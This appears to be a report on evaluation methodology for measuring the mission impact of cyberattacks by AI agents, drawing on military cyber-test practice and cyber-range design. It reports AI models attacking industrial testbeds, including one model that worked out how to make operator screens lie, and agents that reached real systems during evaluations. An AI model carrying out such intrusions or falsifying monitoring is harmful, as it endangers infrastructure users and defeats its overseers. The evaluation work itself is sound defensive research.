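Gilmore's 2014 memorandum groups the minimum data for an adversarial assessment under five headings. The 2025 guidebook has its own list, so some details may have changed. The table applies the 2014 headings to a four-hour flight by the invented drone unit, in which one attacker plays a disloyal maintenance contractor.

| Heading | What the testers record | The invented flight |
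|---|---|---|
| Protect | Each attack technique, its starting point, target and difficulty, how long it took and whether it worked | The attacker logs in to the laptop at 9:00, reaches the relay server at 9:25 and starts to hold back reports at 9:40 |
| Detect | How long the defenders take to notice each intrusion, and what alerts them | At 10:05 an operator realises that the command post has stopped acknowledging reports |
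| React | Who responds, what they do, how long it takes and whether it works | At 10:10 an administrator disconnects the server, which ends the attack |
| Restore | How long the unit takes to regain the capability it lost | At 11:00 a technician finishes restoring the server from a backup |
| Mission effects | The reduction in measures of how well the unit does its mission | The crew sends 28 of 40 positions on time, compared with 38 of 40 on a similar flight without an attack |

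The defenders took 65 minutes to notice the attacker's first login but only 25 minutes to notice that reports were late. They acted within five minutes of noticing. The unit regained its normal capability 80 minutes after the delays began. From these times alone, a commander would know that the unit should watch its laptops more closely, but not how much the attack had harmed the mission.

To measure an attack's effect on the mission, DOT&E asked testers to use the performance measures they already apply to the system for other purposes. The drone crew's measure is the share of positions sent on time, which fell from 95% to 70%, a mission effect of 25 percentage points. Because the measure has nothing to do with computers, the commander can compare the attack's effect with that of fog or a broken camera. One flight is weak evidence, though, because the crew might have sent some positions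 late anyway if the attacked flight happened to meet ships in clusters.

The right measure depends on the system. DOT&E required testers to evaluate fraud alongside other effects on systems that mainly handle financial data. When testing networks that run a whole organisation, they had to consider whether work could continue. Stolen or falsified data can also count if the mission depends on that data. When testers can't measure an effect directly, for example because of safety concerns, independent experts judge whether it would be minor, major or severe.

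### When the defenders cause the loss

Twelve of the drone crew's reports were late. The attacker held back four of them, and the other eight were late because the administrator had stopped the intrusion by disconnecting the server.

All 12 belong in the mission effect. The administrator would have left the server connected without the attack, so the shutdown's effects were "induced by the cyber threat activity", in Gilmore's words, though someone could read that phrase as leaving out the defenders' own actions. The command post also loses the reports no matter who stopped them. And testers who ignored the shutdown would miss an easy method of attack, in which an enemy sets off an alarm to get the defenders to shut down their own server.

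The disconnection may still have been the right decision. An intruder who stayed on the server might have started sending false positions, which could be worse for the command post than none. Testers therefore need to know when the defenders acted as well as the total loss. They can then separate the four reports from the eight and ask whether the crew could have read positions out over the radio while the server was down.

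An AI evaluation that counts only captured flags can badly underestimate an intrusion's effect on a mission. Suppose an agent trips an alarm on its first move and loses its access a minute later, scoring zero. If the defenders then shut down half the network for a day to make sure the agent is gone, the run has still had a large effect on the mission. To detect this effect, the test would need to include defenders with the authority to shut systems down and work that a shutdown would disrupt.

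### Prevent, mitigate, recover and adapt

OPTEVFOR sorts its evidence under four headings from a July 2022 guide to cyber survivability. *Prevent* means protecting and hardening the system's functions against attack. *Mitigate* means detecting and responding to attacks that get through the defences. *Recover* means returning the system to a known good condition, or at least restoring enough of it to complete the mission. *Adapt* means continuing to change the system as threats and vulnerabilities change.

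The first three headings largely match Gilmore's list but combine his headings for detecting and reacting. The cooperative assessment mainly shows how well the system prevents attacks. Navy testers learn about mitigation and recovery by watching the crew during the adversarial assessment. They don't expect the adapt heading to affect how they run tests, presumably because a short test can't show how well engineers will update a system over the years.

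The definition of recovery requires less than a full repair. If the drone crew had switched to the radio at 10:15 and reported the remaining ships on time, the unit would have recovered enough for its mission, even with the server down until 11:00. A report on the computers alone would show the same 50-minute outage whether or not the crew had used the radio. Conversely, a technician might restore the server only after the ships have left the area, too late to help that day's mission.

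The four headings also suggest different remedies. For the drone unit, a new laptop password would help prevent the attack, an alert for missing acknowledgements would help mitigate it, and practice with the radio would help the crew recover.

### How findings become a verdict

Navy testers don't write up each weakness as a separate problem. OPTEVFOR's reason is that an attacker usually needs several weaknesses to affect a mission. It therefore defines a cyber survivability deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that would let an adversary achieve mission impacts from a specific foothold. For the drone unit, a deficiency might read:

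> An insider at the maintenance laptop can use the default password to reach the relay server and delay ship reports. The command post then receives the ships' positions too late to use them.

The laptop is the foothold, the password and the open connection are the chain, and the late reports are the mission impact. A conventional security scan might list the password and the connection on different pages without showing that they are more dangerous together. The server's owner could break this chain by fixing either one. If an outsider could also reach the server over the internet, that would be a different foothold, and the chain from it might still work after both fixes.

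Explaining why late reports matter requires knowledge of the mission, so OPTEVFOR divides the work. The attackers draft the technical account. The operational test director, who belongs to the division responsible for that kind of ship, aircraft or system, explains how the weakness relates to the mission.

A deficiency can describe more harm than anyone saw in the test. OPTEVFOR's attackers won't carry out destructive attacks, and they may act out only some of the attack chains they found. In the drone unit, they might hold back reports for half an hour and then write that a real enemy could have wiped the server. They would have demonstrated the chain up to the server, but they would be relying on expert judgment for the loss of the server itself. That judgment may be sound, since someone who can change every setting on a server can usually delete its contents. But the testers would not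 have seen how the crew coped with a wiped server, and readers need to know which part of the finding the testers observed. Someone evaluating an AI agent on an isolated copy of a network has an advantage, because they can let the agent wipe a server and then restore it themselves.

After the test, a scoring board checks that the testers collected the required data and notes any departures from the plan. For a single system, the board should finish within 30 days of the data's arrival on OPTEVFOR's computers. The cyber division reviews the draft findings for technical accuracy. A working group then goes through them with the test director's division, which assigns each deficiency a severity based partly on how hard the attack would be for a real enemy. Two more boards review the result, and OPTEVFOR's director must agree to the conclusions.

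The end result is a judgment that the system is "Cyber Survivable" or "Not Cyber Survivable". The chapter on the post-test process in OPTEVFOR's handbook has no formula for deriving this judgment from the deficiencies. The boards therefore have to decide how many late ship reports would make the drone system fail, and two careful boards could disagree. The label would be the same for a system that loses a quarter of its mission under attack and a system that loses all of it, so a reader who has to choose between repairs also needs the list of deficiencies.

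A bad verdict is hard to remove. If neither the system nor the threats have changed since the last test, the Navy may decide not to test again, in which case a verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" carries forward. The program office can ask testers to confirm that it has repaired particular deficiencies, but changing the verdict normally takes another formal operational test. The check shows that a repair closed one route of attack, but the verdict covers the whole system, including any routes the repair opened. That is a reason to require another formal test, even if the rule seems strict for a unit that only needed to change a password.

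The Navy's handbook describes how tests are supposed to go, which is weaker evidence than a record of how they went. Outsiders have trouble checking actual tests because OPTEVFOR writes up its findings on classified systems. The secrecy makes sense, since an account of how to stop a ship's mission would help an enemy. AI evaluators would face the same conflict between openness and security if they copied a real utility closely enough to judge convincingly how an intrusion affects its mission. Other researchers would want the details to check the finding, but those details would also help anyone planning to attack the utility.

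## Choosing the mission and writing the impact scale

To judge an intrusion by its effect on a mission, evaluators must first decide which mission matters and how much loss counts as failure. Pentagon teams make these decisions in a mission-based cyber risk assessment, a study of how attacks on a system could harm the work it supports. The Department of War sets the minimum contents of the study in its 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing. Teams repeat the study as the system, the threats and the mission change.

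### From a mission to its machines

Like the Navy's testers, the analysts break the mission into tasks. For each task, they list the functions and data it needs, then the machines that provide them. At the invented water utility, one task is to keep the tanks full. That takes working pumps and correct readings of the water level, which depend on the pump controllers, the level sensors and the network between them. The analysts would leave out the billing server unless an attacker could use it to reach the controllers.

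The team also has to consider threat intelligence, known weaknesses, earlier test results and the organisation's plan for responding to an attack. The response plan matters because defenders can cause much of the loss themselves, as the drone crew's administrator did by disconnecting the relay server. Test planners then use the study to decide what to test first. Already knowing that a component will fail is not an acceptable reason to leave it out of a test.

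*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) works through the example of an invented system for dispatching emergency vehicles. Its three missions are to keep the emergency services in contact, manage the fleet and manage the response to each emergency. A cloud service processes the data, a gateway handles communication with the vehicles, and staff use a terminal. The critical data include each vehicle's location and condition.

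The standard then turns the aim of keeping the mission going during an attack into measurable limits. The vehicle equipment must switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds of detecting a compromise. In that mode, it must still report locations with no more than 10 seconds' delay and maintain basic emergency communications with a 90% success rate. Each component has its own share of these duties. For example, if an attacker takes over a terminal, the gateway must still be able to reach the cloud service and other vehicles within 5 seconds.

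One example finding follows the chain in the other direction. An attacker cuts off the navigation data that the gateway sends to the terminal, and the staff lose their live map. Standard rates the impact as high and assigns it to the mission of managing the fleet, though losing the map would presumably hurt emergency response too.

The limits make the system testable, but none of them measures how late an ambulance arrives. A location report that takes 12 seconds would break the 10-second limit and might delay nobody. A crew that knows the town might also cope without a map. Someone who knows the work therefore has to estimate what a broken limit does to the mission. (The figures are also only illustrative. One of Standard's test cases has a target of 5 seconds for the switch to limited mode, rather than 60.)

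### The Cyber Table Top

The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes one way to carry out the whole assessment. Experts meet to talk through attacks on a mission, without touching the real system. A control team runs the exercise. An operational team of the system's users, defenders, maintainers and engineers plans the mission. An opposing force, ideally of four to eight people, plans attacks to stop it.

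Preparation usually takes 30 to 60 days. The operational team's leader writes the mission first, because the opposing force needs a target. The control team gathers the system's documents and drafts the scales for impact and likelihood.

The exercise itself takes three to five days. A member of the opposing force proposes an attack and explains when in the mission it would happen. The operators describe what they would notice, how they could work around the problem and how long they would need to recover. Discussing each attack takes up to 20 minutes on average. The attacks have to be plausible given the system's documents, but nobody has to prove they work. The organisers also encourage the operators to suggest better ways of disrupting their own mission, which an outside attacker might take months to discover.

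The analysis takes another 30 to 60 days, usually with three working meetings of up to three days each. The analysts give every attack its own row in a table, with its method, assumptions, timing, effect on the operators, impact level and likelihood. They usually use a separate sheet for ways of getting into the system and moving between machines, because these have no mission impact by themselves. Most flags in AI evaluations would belong on that sheet.

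Finally, the team reports its results and recommends, for each attack, whether to test it, study it further, accept the risk or fix the weakness. The list of attacks is a representative sample, and the impact levels are estimates by people who know the work. An AI evaluator could use an exercise like this to choose a mission and an impact scale before paying for a range, but the exercise would provide no evidence that an AI agent could carry out any of the attacks.

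### Five levels of impact

The Department of War offers the following scale as an example. Teams can change the columns to suit their mission and don't have to fill in every row.

| Level | State of the mission | Delay | Lost function | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully capable | Under 5 minutes | None | None |
| 2 | Partially to fully capable | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginal | Public |
| 3 | Partially capable | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Partial | Controlled unclassified |
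| 4 | Not capable to partially capable | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major | Controlled unclassified, or new technology |
| 5 | Not capable | Over 2.5 hours | Severe or total | Classified |

Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, appears at both level 3 and level 4, so a team would have to decide how the two levels differ before using that column.

The guide also contains an invented mission to practise on. A drone unit has to watch a camp called Mordor for 24 hours and send live video to allied forces, in case a man called Sauron visits. The unit has two working drones, which take six-hour turns watching the camp. Flying between the base and the camp takes half an hour, and each drone may need up to five hours of maintenance between flights. If a drone breaks down, the unit needs 18 hours to return it to service.

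Suppose an attacker causes a breakdown that grounds the second drone just before its first flight. The first drone leaves the camp after six hours. It flies home, undergoes five hours of maintenance and flies back, so it can resume watching at hour 12. It leaves again at hour 18, and the repaired drone reaches the camp at hour 24, just as the mission ends. The unit has lost 12 of its 24 hours of video, in two six-hour gaps. If a gap counts as a delay, this is level 5. No data leaked, so the data column gives level 1. The function column could give 3 or 4, depending on whether losing one of two drones is a partial or major loss.

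Suppose a different attacker copies the classified video while both drones work perfectly. Delay and function are at level 1, and data is at level 5.

The guide's text has no rule for combining columns that disagree. If the team takes the highest level in any column, the grounded drone and the copied video both score 5. If it averages the columns, the drone scores about 3 and the video about 2. If it counts only delay, the drone scores 5 and the video 1.

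The right choice depends on why the unit is watching the camp. If the allies only need the video, the mission can still succeed, because they get all of it despite the theft. But if the stolen copy reveals the surveillance and Sauron stays away, the mission has failed even though every drone still works. Averaging is hard to defend here, because low scores in two columns can hide a total failure in the third. Taking the highest level avoids this, but only makes sense if every column describes something the mission needs. The team could also report the columns separately, as "delay 1, function 1, data 5", which takes only a few more words and lets readers see what the attacker did.

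The scale doesn't account for when a delay happens. A 40-minute gap in the video is level 3 whether or not Sauron is in the camp. If he comes and goes during the gap, the unit misses the man it was sent to film. The analysts record when in the mission an attack happens, so they could notice this and adjust the level. For this mission, though, the share of Sauron's visit that the drones film might be a better measure than the length of any delay.

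The Department of War's guide warns that the longer a team waits to finalise its scale, the more it risks inflating or deflating the scores to fit what it already believes. This is good advice, but the guide's timetable only partly follows it. The control team drafts the scale before the exercise, the operators revise it during the exercise, and the final version comes afterwards. By then everyone has heard about the attacks, and a team that wants a dramatic result can lower the threshold for level 5 from 2.5 hours to 2 hours.

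### The risk matrix and its critics

The opposing force rates each attack's likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how much effort the attack takes and how likely it is to succeed. The analysts plot the attack on a grid of 25 squares, with likelihood on the vertical axis and impact on the horizontal. An attack in the top right corner is likely to work and would leave the unit unable to do its mission, while one in the bottom left is unlikely to work and would have little effect on the mission. Colours show which squares deserve the most attention.

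Likelihood here means the chance that an attack would succeed if someone tried it. The team looks for the attacks that could do the most harm and generally doesn't estimate what a particular enemy intends, although intelligence experts, if available, can adjust the ratings. The matrix therefore covers only two of the three factors in the formula for expected harm, the chance of success and the harm per success. It leaves out the chance that anyone will try the attack, so a red square doesn't mean that an attack is coming.

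The best-known criticism of such matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps less than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They put very different risks in the same square, and sometimes rate the smaller of two risks higher. Because the ratings require judgment, two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

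The scale for the drone mission has the first two problems. Delays of 2.6 hours and 24 hours are both level 5, although the second is about nine times as long. The ranking can also go wrong. Suppose likelihood level 3 covers chances of success from 40% to 60%. One attack causes a delay of 2.4 hours and works 60% of the time, for an expected delay of 1.44 hours per attempt. Another causes a delay of 2.6 hours and works 40% of the time, for an expected delay of 1.04 hours. Both have the same likelihood level, but the second has a higher impact level, so it looks worse on the matrix even though its expected delay is more than a quarter shorter.

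Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the most harmful events are the least likely. A smaller matrix shows why. Let likelihood and harm each run from 0 to 1, and let the matrix rate a risk "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above. Suppose that the likelihood and harm of every attack add up to 0.75, so that more harmful attacks are always less likely. An attack with likelihood 0.4 and harm 0.35 is rated "low", and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. An attack with likelihood 0.6 and harm 0.15 is rated "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.09. In every such pair, the attack rated "medium" has the lower expected harm, so an analyst would rank the attacks more accurately by tossing a coin.

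Real attacks won't fall on such a neat line, but the general pattern is plausible for cyber attacks because stopping a mission for a day often takes more steps than stopping it for ten minutes, and each step can fail.

A defender of the method can reply that nobody has to rely on the coloured squares. The analysts' table describes what each attack does to the operators, and the opposing force's leader has to explain a likelihood rating rather than just writing "easy". The team can give decision makers the hours lost and the functions affected, so that 2.6 hours no longer looks the same as 24. If a team uses the matrix only to choose which of its 40 attacks to test first, a rough ranking may be good enough, since the tests will correct some of the mistakes.

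This reply is persuasive only if the people who decide see the hours. The technical briefing includes a matrix with the number of attacks in each square, and the executive briefing is often a shorter version of that briefing. Reporting hours also doesn't improve a likelihood rating based on guesswork. AI evaluators have less need for a matrix because they can count successful runs and measure how long the service was down. Converting those numbers to levels from 1 to 5 would discard information they had already collected.

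### When nobody owns the mission

A military commander can decide how much delay a unit's mission can tolerate, but an AI evaluator who invents a water utility has nobody with that authority to ask, and the choice of levels can change the reported result. In the invented water case, the outage of two hours and forty minutes is only "serious" on the utility's own scale, but it is level 5, "not capable", in the delay column of the drone scale. The two scales suit different work because a town can wait longer for water than an army can wait for news of a fleeing target.

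An AI company that tests its own model would have an interest in where the levels fall, and so might an outside evaluator who wants attention. One remedy is to borrow levels that nobody chose to make an AI model look safe or dangerous, such as the point at which a utility's rules require a boil-water notice. The drawback is that whoever set those levels was probably thinking of burst pipes rather than an attacker who can strike ten towns at once. The evaluator should therefore also publish the hours and the number of households, so that readers who disagree with the levels can apply their own.

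The evaluator also has to choose the mission. The table compares three candidates.

| Mission | What an evaluator could count | What the count could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A water utility delivers safe water at adequate pressure | Households without safe pressure, and for how long | Water that flows normally but is unsafe to drink |
| A hospital treats patients in time | Delays to urgent treatment, and patients sent elsewhere | Harm that appears weeks later, or at the hospitals that take the extra patients |
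| A benefits office pays the right people the right amount on the due date | Late payments, and money sent to the wrong accounts | What a late payment does to someone without savings |

Payments are probably the easiest to score, because nearly all the work happens on computers and each payment either arrives correctly or doesn't. But the date matters, because a six-hour outage could be harmless a week before payday and serious on payday. The hospital is the hardest of the three, because doctors and nurses can keep treating people with paper records, and how well they do it depends on their skill and how busy the night is.

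An agent's result on one mission may be a poor predictor of its result on another. An agent that can redirect payments may be unable to stop a pump. The Department of War tells its testers to cover both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. An AI evaluator could do the same, since testing only the most dangerous mission reveals very little about the most likely one. For an agent used by criminals, that might mean one test with a payments office and one with a hospital.

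### Hours and people

Hours of lost service are easy to measure and explain, but an hour's outage scores the same in a village as in a city. Multiplying the hours by the number of people or households affected fixes this, but the product hides how long each household went without service. The outage in the water case came to 24,000 household-hours, the same total as one hour for 24,000 households or a whole day for 1,000. Most people can get through an hour without water, but after a day some will need help, particularly if they are ill or have small children. The evaluator should report the duration and the number of households separately, and use the product only to compare outages of similar length.

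Neither unit works well for theft, which may cost no hours of service at all.

### Money

An impact scale based on money can cover both theft and lost service, and the Pentagon has a special assessment for systems that handle money. Gilmore (2015), in *Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessment (CEVA)*, told testers to start using it by the next operational test of any business system under his oversight. DOT&E kept the assessment in its 2018 rules for systems that manage funds or financial and business activities. According to *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, a page from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), the concern is economic exploitation through systems used for work such as financial management and payments.

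Suppose a payroll office pays $2,000 each to 10,000 people, and an intruder changes the bank details of 30 of them. The office still pays 99.7% of its staff correctly and on time, and its computers never stop, but the intruder gets $60,000. A scale based on delay would probably put this at level 1, while an economic assessment would focus on the stolen money. The evaluator could also compare the $60,000 with the cost of the attack to help judge whether criminals would find it worthwhile.

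*BountyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, assigns dollar values to AI agents' work based on the rewards companies had paid for 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. These rewards, called bug bounties, ranged from $10 to $30,485. Agents have to find, exploit or repair the flaws. The dollar values show differences that a success rate hides. In the first published results, two agents each found 5% of the flaws, but one agent's finds were worth $2,400 and the other's $1,350.

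A bounty, though, is the price a company pays for a report of a flaw, which may be far from the loss the flaw could cause. It depends partly on the company's budget and on how much it wants outsiders to look for flaws. A small water utility might offer no bounty, so a flaw in its pump controller would be worth nothing on this measure. The payroll figure is closer to a mission effect because it measures what the intruder took from the people the office exists to pay. An advantage of bounties is that companies actually paid them, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent a number.

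Even when an evaluator estimates losses directly, the result depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. If each household in the water case pays $50 a month for water, the utility loses about $1,600 in sales from the outage. If each of the 9,000 households spends $5 on bottled water, they lose $45,000 in total. Neither figure includes the harm to a dialysis patient who misses a treatment. An evaluator could assign a dollar value to that harm too, but most readers would learn more from a sentence about the patient.

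## Building a test environment in which a mission can fail

After choosing a mission and writing an impact scale, an evaluator needs a cyber range on which that mission can fail. An agent can take over every machine on an idle network without affecting a mission, because nobody is relying on the network to carry one out.

### What the range must contain

The table lists seven things a range needs, with an example of each from the invented water utility and what an evaluator can't judge if that thing is missing.

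| What the range needs | At the water utility | What an evaluator can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| A working service under normal load | Tanks that drain as households draw water | Whether the intrusion cost the organisation anything |
| Instruments that measure the output | Pressure gauges in each district | How big the loss was |
| Users | Households, and staff who rely on the office computers | Whom the loss affected, and whether they noticed |
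| Defenders | A night shift with the authority to shut systems down | Whether anyone would have stopped the agent, and what the response would have cost |
| Backups | Saved copies of the controllers' programs | Whether a wiped machine means a short outage or a long one |
| Manual workarounds | Hand switches, and a technician to use them | Whether the mission fails when the computers do |
| Time to recover | A test that continues until pressure is back | How long the loss lasted |

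The load can decide the result. A simple formula gives the time the operators have after the pumps stop:

time until pressure is unsafe = water in the tank above the safe level ÷ water drawn per hour

Suppose the tank held 100 cubic metres above the safe level and the district drew 300 cubic metres an hour at night. Pressure would become unsafe after 20 minutes, as in the invented case. With 1,500 cubic metres, the operators would have had five hours. The technician restarted the pumps 2 hours and 10 minutes after they stopped, so nobody would have lost pressure. In the morning, however, the district might draw 900 cubic metres an hour. The same 1,500 cubic metres would then last only 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the technician would arrive too late. An evaluator who simulated constant night-time demand would not see this failure.

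The evaluator's instruments must be out of the agent's reach. The consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack a laboratory copy of a factory, and one model found a gateway with live connections to 14 industrial devices. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the model worked out that it could send real commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie". (OT, or operational technology, monitors and controls physical processes.) An evaluator who relied on those screens could have wrongly recorded that the factory was running normally. At the water utility, the evaluator would need separate readings taken directly from the simulated pipes.

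The agent should be able to reach backups wherever a real intruder could. If the evaluator keeps them outside the range, every wiped machine can be restored, and recovery looks easier than it would be at a utility that stores its backups on the same network. Leaving out manual controls, by contrast, leads the evaluator to overestimate what the agent could do to real equipment. In one run in Booz Allen's laboratory, a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. On a range without that setting, the motor would have started.

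An outage can also last much longer than the intrusion. Help Net Security mentions an attack, not publicly attributed to AI, that took a UK gas-turbine plant offline for four days. An evaluator who resets the range as soon as the agent finishes would see only the start of such an outage.

### AISI's plans and its ranges

In his February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute's Mahmoud Ghanem said that a range should check whether the attacker achieved a desired effect. For industrial systems, evaluators might emulate a controller and see whether the agent could affect it. He also wanted realistic defensive tools so that evaluators could tell when an agent set off an alarm.

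Ghanem gave several reasons why suitable ranges were rare. The people who know how to build them are busy defending real networks. Ranges for training people often demonstrate one weakness and give the player few other choices. Some companies generate ranges automatically, but it is hard to make the parts fit together so that, for example, a document on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network. A range for mission judgments is even harder to build because its parts also have to depend on one another as they would at a real organisation, where, for example, the pumps should keep running if the billing server fails.

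Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, partly meets Ghanem's aim. The Decoder describes its target as control technology like that used in power plants and factories, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the exercise as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and AISI reported in May 2026 that no model had done so before.

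AISI's two posts on these results give the number of complete attacks, but they don't describe what the simulated plant was producing or how much production the attack stopped. A reader therefore can't rate the three successes on an impact scale, because a real plant might have shut down for a minute or a month. AISI also described both ranges it had at the time, Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, as small, undefended networks that the attacker already had access to. The results don't show whether a plant's operators would have stepped in.

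When the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, military testers would have used a white card, which means giving it access to the control network and letting the run continue. An AI evaluator could do the same. The rest of the run would show only what the agent can do if it gets that far, but most of the mission effect would come from that part of the attack.

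AISI put much more work into the defences of Zero Energy, its hardest range. The simulated company has three separate Windows networks, for corporate work, management and research. It also has a dedicated workstation for its most powerful administrator accounts, and signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Help Net Security reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. But the range has no real users, so an agent could take it over without halting anyone's research.

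### Ranges with physical equipment

Booz Allen's laboratory in Virginia is closer to a working service. It has hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models where the parts of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's goals. One model took control of the robotic arm and moved it, and another got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

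InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that the findings are preliminary and that Booz Allen used two models from leading developers but didn't name them, which makes the results hard to check. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it has some interest in alarming results.

The two outlets describe goals that involve controlling equipment, but a factory's mission is to make goods. Moving the arm might ruin a batch of parts or make no difference. To find out, an evaluator would have the line make a fixed number of parts an hour, then count the good ones before, during and after the attack.

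Booz Allen's models had to wait for human approval before they did anything physical. That is a sensible precaution with real machinery, but it would complicate a test with live defenders, who could use the pause to catch up. The evaluator would have to pause the defenders too, and even then they might spend the time planning their next move.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) already operates a suitable model of a water treatment plant for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 there in summer 2025 to imitate attacks, so that defenders could find gaps and test their repairs. One attack had more than 100 steps, according to PNNL (2026), and the researchers estimate that the AI cut the time needed to reconstruct it from weeks to three hours.

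Hours of work saved are a natural measure for a defenders' tool, but they don't measure what the attack did to the water. Someone could presumably add a simulated town that draws water from the plant and measure the attack's effect on the water too. AI companies would probably need a partner like PNNL to do this. Anthropic says neither it nor PNNL could have run the experiment alone, because PNNL had the physical equipment and the expertise.

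### Deciding whether a range is close enough

The US Navy's testers (OPTEVFOR) can rely on results from a range only after it has been accredited, meaning officially judged close enough to reality for a stated use. They prefer to test real ships and aircraft, and accept a range only when they have tried every option for a real test and none is workable, for example because an attack could kill someone or no ship is available.

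A range can supplement a test on the real ship or replace it. As a supplement, it lets testers look for weaknesses to try on the ship later, or check that their methods won't damage the ship. OPTEVFOR considers replacement much riskier, because the findings then depend on the range alone.

The program office compares the range with the system it is buying. It lists all hardware, software and connections in a table and notes how the two versions differ. It must also explain how each missing part, simulated device or simulated data flow affects the system's behaviour, and state whether the range has the real system's protections switched on.

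AISI published enough caveats about Zero Energy to fill in a small table of this kind. The differences come from Help Net Security's account of those caveats, and the second column is inference.

| How Zero Energy differs from many real organisations | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Nobody responded to alerts | Success looks too easy |
| A Windows feature that protects passwords was off | Success looks too easy |
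| A router mistake let the agent reach internal services directly | Success looks too easy |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Success looks too easy, compared with an organisation that updates promptly |
| There were no old, forgotten systems | Success looks too hard |
| There were no real users | Unclear, since the agent had nobody to deceive and nobody could notice it |
| There were no cloud services | Unclear, since the agent had fewer ways in and faced fewer security tools |

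Some of the errors make the result too high and others make it too low, so a reader can't correct for them just by marking the result down. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of the gaps are also hard to close. AISI turned off the Windows security feature because it didn't work well with nested virtualization, which runs simulated computers inside other simulated computers. Ghanem had favoured that technique because it made the range more realistic by letting AISI include Windows machines and realistic monitoring.

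OPTEVFOR warns that a range can produce false positives, which are weaknesses that exist only in the range, and false negatives, which are weaknesses in the real system that the range lacks. False positives waste the time of people who try to confirm them, and false negatives may leave a real weakness undocumented. The route through Zero Energy's router would be a false positive for any company that had set up its router properly.

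An evaluator can make the same two errors about a mission effect. If the water range has no hand switches, it may show an outage that a technician would have prevented. If it simulates only the tank's water level, it will miss the pressure surge that can burst pipes when pumps stop suddenly. The evaluator would then report a few hours of low pressure where a real town might have had days of repairs.

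Navy testers can catch these errors by testing on the real ship afterwards, though this takes time because they must check that the weaknesses they found in the laboratory also exist on the ship before they stage the attack. AI evaluators can't run a second test like this on live services, because agents have reached real systems during cyber evaluations, as AISI and Anthropic both reported in 2026.

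OPTEVFOR must list the use of a range as a limitation in its test plans and rate how serious that limitation is. The rating may be "minor" if the range is nearly identical to the real system and a real test will follow. It should be at least "major" if the range differs so much that it supports only a limited search for weaknesses and no real test will follow. A simplified utility that an AI evaluator builds from scratch would usually be at least a "major" limitation, and the evaluator ought to report this as prominently as the result.

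OPTEVFOR can accredit a range fully, accredit it with limitations or refuse, depending on what the range will be used for. Zero Energy might deserve accreditation for testing whether an agent can take over an unmonitored network, but it wouldn't deserve any for measuring how long a research company would have to stop work.

Planners should finish assessing the range before the test, but OPTEVFOR makes the formal decision afterwards, before anyone signs the final report. The delay lets OPTEVFOR account for faults found only during the test, such as the router mistake. But it also lets evaluators blame the range for a result they dislike, or overlook its faults when they like the result. An AI evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing the table of differences before the first run and listing later discoveries separately.

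Someone other than a range's builder should decide whether to use it. The program office makes a recommendation, but OPTEVFOR decides, and the Pentagon's test office also has to agree for the programs it oversees. AI evaluators have no obvious equivalent. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy is a start, but a review of a network's security architecture can't establish whether a simulated water supply behaves like a real one. An evaluator would need to ask water engineers about that.

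### The people in the range

Even a perfect copy of the machines may not be enough, because people may not behave on it as they would at work. OPTEVFOR therefore warns that testers who use only a range may be unable to tell whether a system would survive an attack.

Staff in a laboratory cyber test know an attack is coming, so they may recognise in a minute what would take them an hour on an ordinary night. This makes the attack look less harmful. They also have no customers calling and no manager who will ask why they shut down the pumps, so they may disconnect equipment too readily, which makes the attack look more harmful.

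Whether the operators expect an attack can make a large difference to the outcome, even if the agent does exactly the same thing. Suppose the operators in the invented case spent 40 minutes trying to restart the pumps remotely, called the technician at 1:40 and waited 90 minutes for her to arrive. If they had expected an attack and called her at 1:00, she would have started the pumps at 2:30, and pressure would have been back by 3:20. The outage would have lasted two hours and totaled 18,000 household-hours instead of 24,000.

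Since AI evaluators have to use ranges, they may never be able to say whether a particular utility would survive an attack. They can still make a narrower claim, such as "When the operators waited 40 minutes to call a technician, this agent left 9,000 households without safe pressure for two hours and forty minutes." This finding describes the agent under stated conditions, so it holds even if real operators wouldn't wait 40 minutes. But to estimate how much harm to expect, a government needs to know how long real operators would wait, which it can't learn from a range.

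The warning matters most for missions that people can rescue, such as treating patients, which are also among the missions that evaluators have most reason to worry about. It matters less when the harm is over before anyone could respond. If an agent copies a database in four minutes, what the night shift usually does will hardly change the loss.

Evaluators could make the test somewhat more realistic by having staff work ordinary shifts on the range for a month, handling routine faults and calls from actors playing customers, without knowing which night the attack will come. But nearly all of those nights would produce no data about the agent, and the staff would still know that no real household could lose its water.

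### Cheaper substitutes

Few evaluators will pay to run a test environment for a month in which little happens on most nights. They can save money by simulating parts of the organisation, but each substitute makes some judgments less reliable. OPTEVFOR has a good rule for simulated devices and data flows that also applies here, which is to list each substitute and explain how it affects the result.

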